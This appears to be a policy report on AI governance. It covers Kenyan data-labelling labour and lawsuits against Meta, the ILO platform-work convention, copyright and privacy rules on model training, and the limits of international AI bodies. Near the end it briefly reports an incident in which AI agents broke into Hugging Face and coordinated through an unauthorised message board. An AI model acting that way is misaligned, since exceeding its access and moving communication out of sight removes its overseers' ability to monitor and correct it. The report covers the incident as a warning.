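In late 2021 OpenAI wanted people to sort passages of violent and sexual text by type, so that it could train a filter to catch them. It hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama also provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, which involves reviewing posts and removing those that break the site's rules.

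Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama put their pay at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and said the $12.50 also had to cover premises, managers and quality checks. On these figures, between 11 and 30 percent of the price reached the labellers. The price OpenAI paid limited their wages, although OpenAI signed no employment contracts in Kenya.

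| Link in the chain | What it controls | Its duties to the worker | How the work can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Price, deadlines, often the software | Usually none | It changes supplier |
| Outsourcing firm | Wages, shifts, counselling | Employment law where the office is | It moves the project to another office |
| Online platform | Rate per task, access to tasks, account closures | Often only its own terms | It closes to one country and recruits in another |

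An outsourcing firm normally employs its labellers, so Sama must follow Kenyan rules on minimum wages, notice and safety. A platform hands out tasks to people working at home and often classes them as self-employed, which can put them outside those rules. Its standard terms may also put disputes under the law and courts of a distant country (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*), where few workers would sue over a few unpaid hours.

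Clients and platforms have left Kenya abruptly several times. In January 2023 Meta, Facebook's owner, decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran in Nairobi. More than 200 people lost their jobs, many of them foreigners who also lost their work permits, and the contractor Majorel took over the work. The news site Rest of World reported that Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the US company Scale AI, shut out its Kenyan workers at short notice in March 2024. A year later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Majorel moderating Facebook posts in Ghana, where workers were preparing lawsuits of their own.

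After Sama gave up content moderation, it kept labelling data for Meta. The Associated Press article *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Meta ended the labelling contract in April 2026 and that Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs.

These cases show how quickly work can leave, but not that weak law attracts it. Clients also choose countries for wages, languages and internet connections, and low pay and weak enforcement often go together. Testing this properly would mean comparing where clients sent the same task before and after one country tightened its rules, but no such study seems to exist.

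### What workers report

Surveys of platform workers give the broadest picture of pay, though the large ones predate ChatGPT. One published in 2021 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, found that people on online platforms earned $3.40 an hour on average and that half earned less than $2.10. The ILO's 2018 survey of 3,500 workers in 75 countries found that they spent about 20 unpaid minutes, mostly looking for tasks, for every paid hour, which reduces an advertised rate of $3 an hour to $2.25.

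Exposure to harmful material is harder to measure. The labour-rights group Equidem interviewed 113 labellers and moderators in countries including Kenya, Ghana and Colombia for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), and recorded more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project that began publishing in 2024, workers investigate and describe their own workplaces. Both explain well how quotas, secrecy agreements and too little counselling lead to harm, but neither shows how common it is, because people who have suffered are more likely to come forward.

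Medical evidence from the Kenyan lawsuits has a similar weakness. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all 144 former Facebook moderators he assessed, with severe or extremely severe symptoms in 81 percent. The moderators were all suing Meta and had volunteered for assessment, and there was no comparison group. But even if the other 41 claimants had been healthy, more than 60 percent of all 185 would have had severe or extremely severe symptoms.

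Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Both the wage claim and Perrigo's figures could be true, since Kenya's minimum wage is very low. Meta requires its contractors to pay above the local industry standard, which is a weak requirement where the whole industry pays little.

### Can Kenyan courts reach the client?

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor psychological support and retaliation for trying to form a union. Meta replied that it was a foreign company with no business in Kenya and that it had never employed him.

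In February 2023 a judge of Kenya's labour court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, says Meta's products and advertising revenue in Kenya helped to persuade the judge. The passages of the ruling that appear in the Court of Appeal's judgment, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), are more cautious. The judge wanted to give Motaung a fair chance to apply for permission to serve court papers on Meta abroad, and he granted that permission in January 2024.

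About 185 moderators dismissed by Sama brought a second case in March 2023. They alleged that the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. A judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they had used Facebook's own software for their work. In June 2023 the court ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Settlement talks failed that autumn.

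Both sides' arguments on appeal depended on where the events had happened. Meta's lawyer argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply outside the country. The moderators' lawyer answered that her clients were not asking the court to apply it abroad, since Sama had brought Motaung to Nairobi and the alleged wrongs took place there. She added that Meta earned money from Kenyan users and paid Kenya's tax on digital services.

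In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead against Meta. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the judges also overturned the order that had suspended the moderators' dismissals and kept them on the payroll, a part of the ruling that campaigners mention less often. Kenya's courts can therefore hear a case against a foreign client, but the workers go without pay until it ends.

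The former Facebook moderators' case against Meta in Kenya could take years more. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the labour court postponed long-awaited rulings in February 2026. In April it ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The order decided nothing about the moderators' claims, though some headlines presented it as a victory for them. The case was back in court on 19 October, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, and the judges have still made no findings on the allegations. If the moderators win, they may have to collect the money from companies based in California and Ireland.

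The litigation has nonetheless widened. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a further suit by 30 people. In April 2025, Kenya's High Court also decided that it could hear a claim that Facebook's algorithms spread incitement during the war in Ethiopia, though that case concerns harm to users, not workers.

### The bill to change who counts as the employer

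Kenya's parliament could undo much of this. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill would rewrite the definitions of "employee" and "employer" in the Employment Act, define business process outsourcing, and set out the responsibilities of outsourcing firms. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, presents the bill as a gain for workers. allAfrica reported in July that he told lawmakers the old act assumed a physical office and the bill would "fully recognise remote workers".

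Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers' representatives object to three clauses they say favour foreign investors. They could be right even if the bill also helps workers. If the law names the outsourcing firm as the employer, a person labelling images at home can identify her employer. But she may lose the ability to sue the client, because the "true employer" ruling depended on a judge being free to look past the contract and ask who controlled the work.

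The bill is not yet law, as far as public reports show. A court dismissed a challenge to it as premature, and its last reported stage was second reading in the National Assembly in July 2026. The government's policy is mixed, as it has also proposed that AI companies and outsourcing firms meet local duty-of-care standards.

In December 2024, President William Ruto gave a motive for the change when he told an audience that nobody would take outsourcing companies to court again. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has effectively sided with Meta. If parliament passes the clauses and courts read them as the critics do, Kenya will be a clearer example of a government lowering protection to attract mobile work than any in the record on frontier safety. The people harmed would mostly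 live in Kenya, which in theory should make its government careful, but many of the moderators came from other African countries and cannot vote there.

### What the ILO adopted in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding international standard for work through digital platforms. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each member state sends four delegates, who vote separately: two for its government, one for employers and one for workers. The American and New Zealand governments voted against, and the British and Indian governments abstained, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026).

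The convention covers online work as well as deliveries and taxis. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation among the jobs covered. Every platform worker, employed or not, would have the right to organise, protection from forced labour and discrimination, and a safe workplace. Workers could also leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in serious and imminent danger. De Stefano thinks this would let an online worker stop viewing harmful content without penalty, although the word "imminent" fits slow psychological damage poorly.

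Article 10 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) guarantees the minimum wage only to workers in an employment relationship. Governments need only consider extending it to the self-employed. National Law Review's summary wrongly states that minimum wages apply whatever a worker's status. Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* notes that the final text does not include a presumption that platform workers are employees. The Convention asks governments to make sure that workers are classified according to the facts of their work.

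The convention covers work done through outsourcing firms less well than work done through platforms. Under Article 1, a digital labour platform uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work. Remotasks would almost certainly qualify, but an office in Nairobi where human managers assign shifts might not, and its staff would then have only ordinary labour law to protect them. The convention also puts its main duties on platforms and on the intermediaries between platform and worker, and treats the AI company at the top of the chain only as the "recipient or requestor" of the service. However, Article 4 requires governments to define the safety responsibilities of "other relevant actors", and a government could count clients such as AI companies among these.

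Under Article 19 of the ILO convention, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" apply to cross-border contracts. De Stefano argues that this provision and the right to accessible remedies in Article 21 together stop a platform from using a foreign-court clause to defeat a worker's claim. He helped the workers' side during the negotiations and drafted a model text for the international union confederation. A platform's lawyers would probably give more weight to the word "preferably". His claim that the convention sets minimum standards is better supported, because the ILO's constitution protects any national rule that is more favourable to workers.

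### How a convention binds a country

A country is bound by an ILO convention only if it ratifies it, which means formally registering its consent with the ILO. Once a convention is adopted, the ILO's constitution requires member governments to bring it before their legislature or other competent authority, normally within a year, but that body is free to reject it. Convention No. 193 comes into force a year after the second ratification, and a state that has ratified it can't withdraw until it has been in force for ten years.

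States that ratify a convention report regularly to the ILO on how they have applied it, and a committee of independent legal experts publishes comments on the reports. Unions and employers' organisations can file a representation that a state is breaking a convention. Another state that has ratified the same convention can file a complaint, which may lead to a commission of inquiry. The ILO can't fine anyone or close a company, but once a country has written the convention into its own law, workers may be able to sue a platform in that country's courts.

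A state that does not ratify the convention has none of these obligations, because treaties bind only states that consent to them. All ILO members are expected to respect basic principles such as freedom of association and a safe workplace, but these do not include detailed rules on pay, account closures or contracts for labellers. The United States is unlikely to ratify, but an American platform would still have to follow the convention's rules in any country that had ratified and implemented them, because Article 24 applies to platforms operating, and people working, in that country's territory.

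No state appears to have ratified so far, so the convention can't come into force before December 2027. Unions are campaigning for ratification in Mauritius and Nigeria. Tribune Online's *ITUC-Africa, NLC, TUC, GIZ push for Nigeria’s ratification of ILO C193* quotes the African union leader Akhator Joel Odigie, who warns of a race to the bottom in which workers accept ever lower rates to win jobs. A country that ratifies first runs the risk described in the two-country game, since a platform can close to its workers and recruit in a neighbouring country. The convention would remove that risk only if the main labelling countries ratified together.

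### When software manages the workers

Platforms often use software to assign tasks, score the results and close accounts. A labeller whose accuracy score falls may lose her income overnight without learning why. The ILO convention would require platforms to tell workers about such systems in advance and, on request, to explain in writing significant decisions that harm them. Platforms would also have to review account closures "as appropriate" and with "appropriate human involvement".

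The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. It also presumes an employment relationship where the facts show that the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive applies to platform work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it covers a data labeller in Lisbon but not one in Nairobi who does the same task for the same client.

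The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers too. It classes software used to hire, monitor, promote or dismiss people as high-risk, and will require human oversight and notice to workers. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, but its ban on most emotion-recognition software at work has applied since February 2025. California adopted a law in September 2026 on firing decisions made by AI alone, eleven months after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on automated management. Like other employment law, it does little for people abroad who label data for Californian companies.

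All these rules depend on where the worker is. The strictest protect workers in rich countries, but companies can send data labelling elsewhere. A law could instead require client companies to address working conditions at their suppliers. The EU's corporate due diligence directive does this for very large companies, but lawmakers have narrowed and postponed it.

### Would a floor remove the jobs?

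Outsourced labelling can raise incomes. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) ran a randomised trial of Sama's programme in Nairobi and found that people who were offered training and a job referral later earned more and were less often unemployed. The trial took place before labelling for chatbots became common, and it compared a job at Sama with no such offer. It did not test the effects of higher pay or better counselling in the same job.

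Opponents of a floor argue that clients would leave if costs rose, and the 1,108 layoffs at Sama show how much damage one client's exit can do. Based on the contract figures, however, the added cost appears modest. Before any extra tax, doubling take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour would add about 11 to 16 percent to OpenAI's hourly price of $12.50, even if Sama passed on the whole increase. That might still be enough to lose a contract if a neighbouring country had no such rule.

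Research on clothing factories gives some idea of how employers react. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, studied Indonesian plants during campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok in the 1990s. Wages rose strongly at the targeted plants with no significant loss of jobs, although profits fell and some smaller plants were more likely to close. A labelling project is easier to move than a factory, so this evidence probably understates the risk of job losses for data workers.

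The objection also depends on the kind of minimum proposed. A single world wage of, say, $10 an hour would wipe out most of Kenya's cost advantage and probably many of its jobs. The ILO convention instead refers to each country's own minimum wage, so Kenyan labour would remain much cheaper than German labour. The convention's other protections, such as prompt payment, an explanation when an account is closed and the right to organise, cost far less than a large pay rise. Psychological care for people who view violent material all day costs more, but a client that would leave a country over that cost is already relying on workers to bear it.

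## How differing data rules shape where and how models are trained

Copyright law generally applies where the copying happens, so the choice of server can decide whether training was lawful. Because a developer can copy a huge collection of text to a server abroad within hours, copyright rules may draw training to permissive countries. Privacy rules can instead keep personal data in strict countries, because many governments restrict its export.

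### One set of articles under five copyright laws

Suppose a company wants to train a commercial model on ten million news articles that anyone can read online. The company has no licence, and the publisher's website carries a machine-readable notice that refuses this use.

| Place of copying | May the company go ahead? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Usually yes | Whether the copying unreasonably harms the publisher |
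| Singapore | Yes | Whether the company has lawful access to the articles |
| European Union | No | The publisher's notice |
| United States | Unclear | A court's view of fair use |
| United Kingdom | Probably not | The exception covers only non-commercial research |

Japan has the broadest copyright exception. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone copy works for data analysis, commercially or not, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the works themselves and the copying doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Under government guidance from 2024, a developer can lose the exception by training a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works, or by getting past a block on crawlers at a site that plans to sell its articles for data analysis.

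Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act also allows copying for commercial data analysis, and a publisher can't override this by contract. But the company doing the copying must have lawful access to the work, so the exception wouldn't apply if it bypassed a paywall, and it may not use the copies for anything else.

In the EU, a 2019 directive lets companies mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. The publisher's notice reserves that right, but it would not stop a university from mining the same articles for scientific research.

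American copyright law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on *fair use*, a defence that weighs factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. Three federal judges, all sitting in trial courts, applied it to AI training in 2025. Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a competing legal search tool. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had shown too little harm to their sales, but he added that such training would often be unlawful. For news articles, much could depend on whether the model's answers replace a subscription.

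British law allows data analysis without a licence only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, and many musicians, writers and publishers opposed it.

### How the place of training decided Getty's claim

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the British courts over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty accused Stability of taking 12 million pictures from the agency's website for training, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. Stability did not deny copying Getty's images, but argued that none of the copying had taken place in the UK.

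Getty hoped to show that some of the training had happened in Britain because some of Stability's staff and contractors worked there. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, the attempt failed because Stability had kept few records of what happened where, and Getty, rushing to trial, did not properly follow up the leads it had. Stability's witnesses then testified that all the training had run on cloud servers abroad and that nobody had needed to download the datasets to a British computer. Getty dropped the training claim at the end of the trial in June 2025, which also ended its database rights claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

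The judge, Joanna Smith, never decided whether the training would have been lawful in Britain, because Getty had dropped its claims about it. In her December ruling on the final order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), in the High Court of England and Wales, she had the order state that Getty had fought these claims up to closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest, in Britain or elsewhere, that the court had ruled on them.

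Getty used its remaining copyright claim to try to get round the problem of location. Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the finished model was an infringing copy simply because training Stable Diffusion in Britain would have been unlawful. Stability replied that an infringing copy must first be a copy, and that the model's weights do not store any photograph. Smith agreed with Stability in November 2025, but gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the question before. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in early November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and a judgment still appears to be pending.

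If Getty wins, a company that trains a model abroad could face British copyright law when it brings the model to Britain. A developer that keeps its weights on a foreign server and sells only online access might still be unaffected, since it could argue that it had imported nothing. If Getty loses, companies that train outside the UK will continue to "face little legal threat inside it", the position described in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (Gringras and Righini, 2025).

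A week after Smith's ruling, a Munich court took a different view of what weights contain. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society, it held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them. The evidence also differed, as simple prompts could reproduce the lyrics. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court has since suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, though the court doesn't have to follow such advice. Claims about what a model contains or produces are harder to escape by moving the training, because the model and its answers reach users in the country where the rights owner sues.

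### The EU's duty for models trained elsewhere

The EU tries to limit the effect of differing copyright rules by attaching a copyright duty to the sale of a model. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including publishers' opt-outs. Recital 106 adds that this applies wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in the EU by following lower standards abroad. In effect, a company that copied news articles in Tokyo would have to respect the publishers' opt-outs to sell the model in Paris.

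This may not hold up in court, because the sentence about location appears only in the recital, and recitals help to interpret a law but cannot create duties. A developer could argue that EU copyright law does not govern copying in Japan, so its policy for complying with that law need not cover such copying. The Commission could answer that this reading would leave the duty with almost no effect, because companies train most of the largest models outside Europe.

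Compliance is also hard to check. Under the Act's recitals, the Commission's AI Office should not examine training data work by work. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, which names the largest web domains they scraped but not individual articles. A publisher that found its site on the list could complain, but the Act gives it no right to damages. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice promise to respect opt-outs when they crawl the web, but Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

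The duty could still greatly affect companies that want to comply, because they would have to either leave the publisher's articles out of every version of a model or train a separate model for Europe.

### A legal basis for training on personal data

Most large collections of web text contain names, opinions and details of people's lives. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. Consent is one, but a developer can't ask everyone whose data is in the collection. AI companies therefore usually rely on *legitimate interest*. The company must pursue a lawful, real and clearly defined interest, need the data for it, and show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in 2024 that AI developers can meet this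 test, but said each case has to be assessed individually.

For example, Meta paused plans to train on its European users' public posts in June 2024, after the Irish regulator intervened. It began training in May 2025 and let users object. In the United States, Meta did not need the kind of legal ground that EU law requires for this training.

The European Commission proposed easing the data rules in November 2025. A new Article 88c would have stated that companies may develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* follows the article through the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The Cypriot presidency kept the article in February 2026 but moved it to a recital in May, and the Irish presidency restored it in September as Article 88 bis. The governments agreed their position on 21 October. The law has not changed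 yet, and Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027.

Critics disagree about how much the article would do. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, says AI companies would enjoy a presumption that their interest overrides people's rights, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. European Law Blog reads the article more narrowly, as answering the first part of the test in advance for anyone working on AI. The other two parts would remain, although the answer to the first could influence them. The blog also notes that "operation" covers what people type into a chatbot, including facts about third parties, and that these people face different risks from those whose old posts were used for training. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but regulators with little time may well apply the article as noyb fears.

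The Council would also add a limited exception for using sensitive data, such as health records, in AI development, and a new Article 25a on *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for one organisation and not for another. If a platform replaces its users' names with codes and keeps the key, the data remains personal for the platform. An independent developer that receives the data without the key, and has no reasonable means of identifying anyone, could train on it outside the GDPR. So although the Council can claim that it kept the definition of personal data, noyb can claim that the definition would cover less data.

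Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), but The Paypers counts Germany among the supporters. The German objections that Rudl reports concerned cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

### Moving personal data across borders

A legal ground for using data does not by itself permit sending it abroad. The GDPR allows transfers to countries whose data protection the European Commission has found equivalent to the EU's in an *adequacy decision*. Japan, South Korea and the UK have one. The decision for the United States covers only companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. The EU's top court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. A lower EU court upheld the current one in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

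Companies can otherwise use *standard contractual clauses*, template terms in which the recipient promises European levels of protection. But the sender has to check whether the recipient's government could override those promises. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data without proven safeguards. Viewing data from abroad thus counts as a transfer under European rules, whereas it is disputed whether online access to Fable 5 was an export under American rules. Völkerrechtsblog cites the case of Uber, which the Dutch authority fined €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. Uber argued that it needed no transfer mechanism because its Dutch and American companies were jointly responsible for the data.

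China restricts exports of personal data by volume and sensitivity. Under rules from March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before sending abroad the sensitive data of more than 10,000 people, or the ordinary data of more than a million, in a year. Smaller exports need a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest need neither.

The US rules depend on where the data goes. A Justice Department programme, in force since April 2025, bans or restricts deals that give six named countries, including China and Russia, or people and firms linked to them, bulk access to Americans' sensitive data. For health data, bulk means data on more than 10,000 people. The programme applies even to data that a company has stripped of names or encrypted, so it has no equivalent of the European route through pseudonymised data. In one of the Department's examples, a company may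 breach the rules just by knowingly selling access in a named country to a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on.

A hospital group with 20,000 patients in each of Germany, China and the United States might want to train one diagnostic model on all their records.

| Records from | Training in Singapore | Training in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Standard clauses, plus a legal ground for using health data | The same, but the clauses are much harder to defend |
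| China | Government security assessment | No export |
| United States | Possible, with a ban on passing the data to the named countries if the group sells or licenses it | Banned or subject to strict security conditions |

The group could instead train in each country and combine the resulting weights. That works only if the weights are not personal data, which must be assessed model by model under the European regulators' 2024 opinion. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* points out that the Getty ruling, which found no copies in the weights, may conflict with privacy regulators' answer.

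### What countries have agreed

Three international instruments deal with data flows or privacy, and none of them would settle the hospital group's problem.

| Instrument | Members | Legal force | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108+ | Open to the 55 parties to a 1981 Council of Europe treaty, and to others | Binding once in force | The United States and China; any specific rule on AI training |
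| Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum | Nine, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Voluntary certificates for companies | The EU and China; whether training is lawful |
| WTO e-commerce agreement | About 80 negotiating members, including the EU and China but not the United States | Binding on those that join, once in force | Cross-border data flows and data localisation |

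Convention 108+ updates the 1981 treaty and needs 38 ratifications to take effect, which it had not received by late 2025. It requires consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law" for using personal data, so a country that permitted AI training by statute and one that required consent could both comply. Parties may not normally block data transfers to each other on privacy grounds, but members of a regional bloc with its own harmonised rules, such as the EU, are exempt.

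The Forum certifies companies that follow common privacy practices, and national authorities can punish a company that breaks its promises. A certificate makes transfers easier between members whose laws recognise it, but doesn't replace the GDPR's clauses.

Negotiators left rules on data flows, the subject that matters most here, out of the WTO text they published in July 2024, after the United States withdrew its support for such rules in October 2023. India and South Africa then objected to adding the agreement to the WTO's rules, which requires consensus. Some regional trade agreements do restrict data localisation, with exceptions for public policy.

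Copyright, by contrast, has international minimum rules. Under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, countries may make exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with normal sales of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. Japan's exception borrows part of this wording. No government appears to have challenged another's exception for AI training, so it is unclear which ones the rules forbid.

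### Do permissive rules attract training?

No study appears to show that a frontier developer has chosen a training site because of copyright or privacy law. Training abroad protected Stability in the Getty case, but the case does not show that Stability trained abroad for that reason. It rented Amazon's servers, and the supply of chips is probably enough to explain that choice. Japan has had a broad copyright exception since 2019, yet most notable models come from the United States and China, although developers do not always train in their home country.

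In its 2024 consultation, which argued for changing the law, the British government claimed that unclear law kept leading developers from training models in the UK. It said small British companies suffered most because they can't easily train abroad. Better evidence comes from *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2015), which found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where scholars needed the copyright owner's consent. That suggests copyright law affects how much mining happens, but the study doesn't show whether companies move training abroad, because it compared countries' research publications and universities can't relocate as companies can.

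Competition may affect lawmakers more than it affects where companies put their servers. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that America would lose the AI race if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones lost fair use. The European Commission also cites competitiveness to justify the EU's data proposal, which would loosen protections that bind companies today. The Paypers reports that, according to critics, few European companies have the data or capital to benefit, so American companies could gain most. It also notes that Ireland, whose presidency restored the AI article, hosts the EU headquarters of most American and Chinese AI companies. But the Commission wrote the article, and the Cypriot presidency had at first kept it, so Irish interests cannot be the whole explanation. Australia resisted similar pressure in October 2025, when its government ruled out a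 copyright exception for AI training.

### What data localisation costs

*Data localisation* is a requirement to store or process data inside a country. Strict conditions on data exports can have the same effect, because a company may find it simpler to keep data in the country than to prove that each transfer is safe. Völkerrechtsblog argues, without giving figures, that companies are already building separate data systems for each region, that small firms can't afford to duplicate their infrastructure, and that scattered storage can be harder to secure.

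In *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), the OECD and the WTO estimated that world output would fall by about 5 percent and exports by about 10 percent if every country fully restricted data flows. If every country dropped its rules on data flows, output would fall by about 1 percent because people and companies would trust foreign services less. Open flows with safeguards would raise output by nearly 2 percent. These estimates come from a model of the whole economy and depend heavily on the value it assigns to trust. They do not measure the cost of training AI under separate national rules.

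*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud provider and found that, two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American ones. It estimated that the law made data about 20 percent more expensive for the European companies. This is the closest available measurement of what strict privacy rules cost, but the records predate the boom in generative AI, and the study does not count the benefit to the people whose data the companies no longer held.

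Transfer rules also divide the market for finished services. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent German users' data to China without adequate safeguards. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a German company can run the models on its own servers without sending anything to China.

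## What international bodies can and cannot do

Governments can negotiate common AI rules in about a dozen international bodies, but almost none of them could make a developer comply. A body's ability to set and enforce minimum rules depends on which of six powers it has: establishing facts, convening governments, writing non-binding rules, making binding ones, inspecting whether states or companies comply, and penalising those that don't.

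The table shows what each body can do about AI as of December 2026. "Unused" means the body has a legal power but has not applied it to AI.

| Body | Establish facts | Convene | Non-binding rules | Binding rules | Inspect | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UN General Assembly | No | Yes | Yes | Unused | No | No |
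| UN Security Council | Unused | Yes | Yes | Unused | Unused | Unused |
| OECD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unused | No | No |
| UNESCO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unused | No | No |
| G7 and G20 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI summits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe | No | Yes | Yes | By treaty | No | No |
| US–China dialogue | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The table leaves out the ILO and the EU. The ILO's powers over labour standards are similar to the Council of Europe's. The EU can inspect and fine companies because its member states gave it that authority.

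### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two AI bodies in one resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments, companies and civil society groups. The EU's representative welcomed the consensus behind the resolution, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

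The Panel may not recommend policies. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It analyses existing research, so it depends on what developers and testing institutes choose to publish. Its September brief on the risk of losing human control of AI covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Panel called this one of the clearest real-world warnings so far, but it could examine the incident only because the companies involved had disclosed it. Frontier laboratories have no duty to engage with the Panel, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged them to do so when he welcomed the brief, according to the Emirati news agency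 WAM (2026).

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of emerging agreement. A government could accept at least two of these without changing any law. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they are that AI promises much for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.

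The Dialogue's mandate explains this result. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) quotes its purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing best practices, which does not include negotiating rules. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the Dialogue's work on safety, complain that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks. They ask for a formal channel from the Panel to the Dialogue, a trust fund to pay for poorer countries' participation, and a reference baseline compiled from existing frameworks. The baseline would show governments which minimum rules already exist, but it would not oblige them to adopt any.

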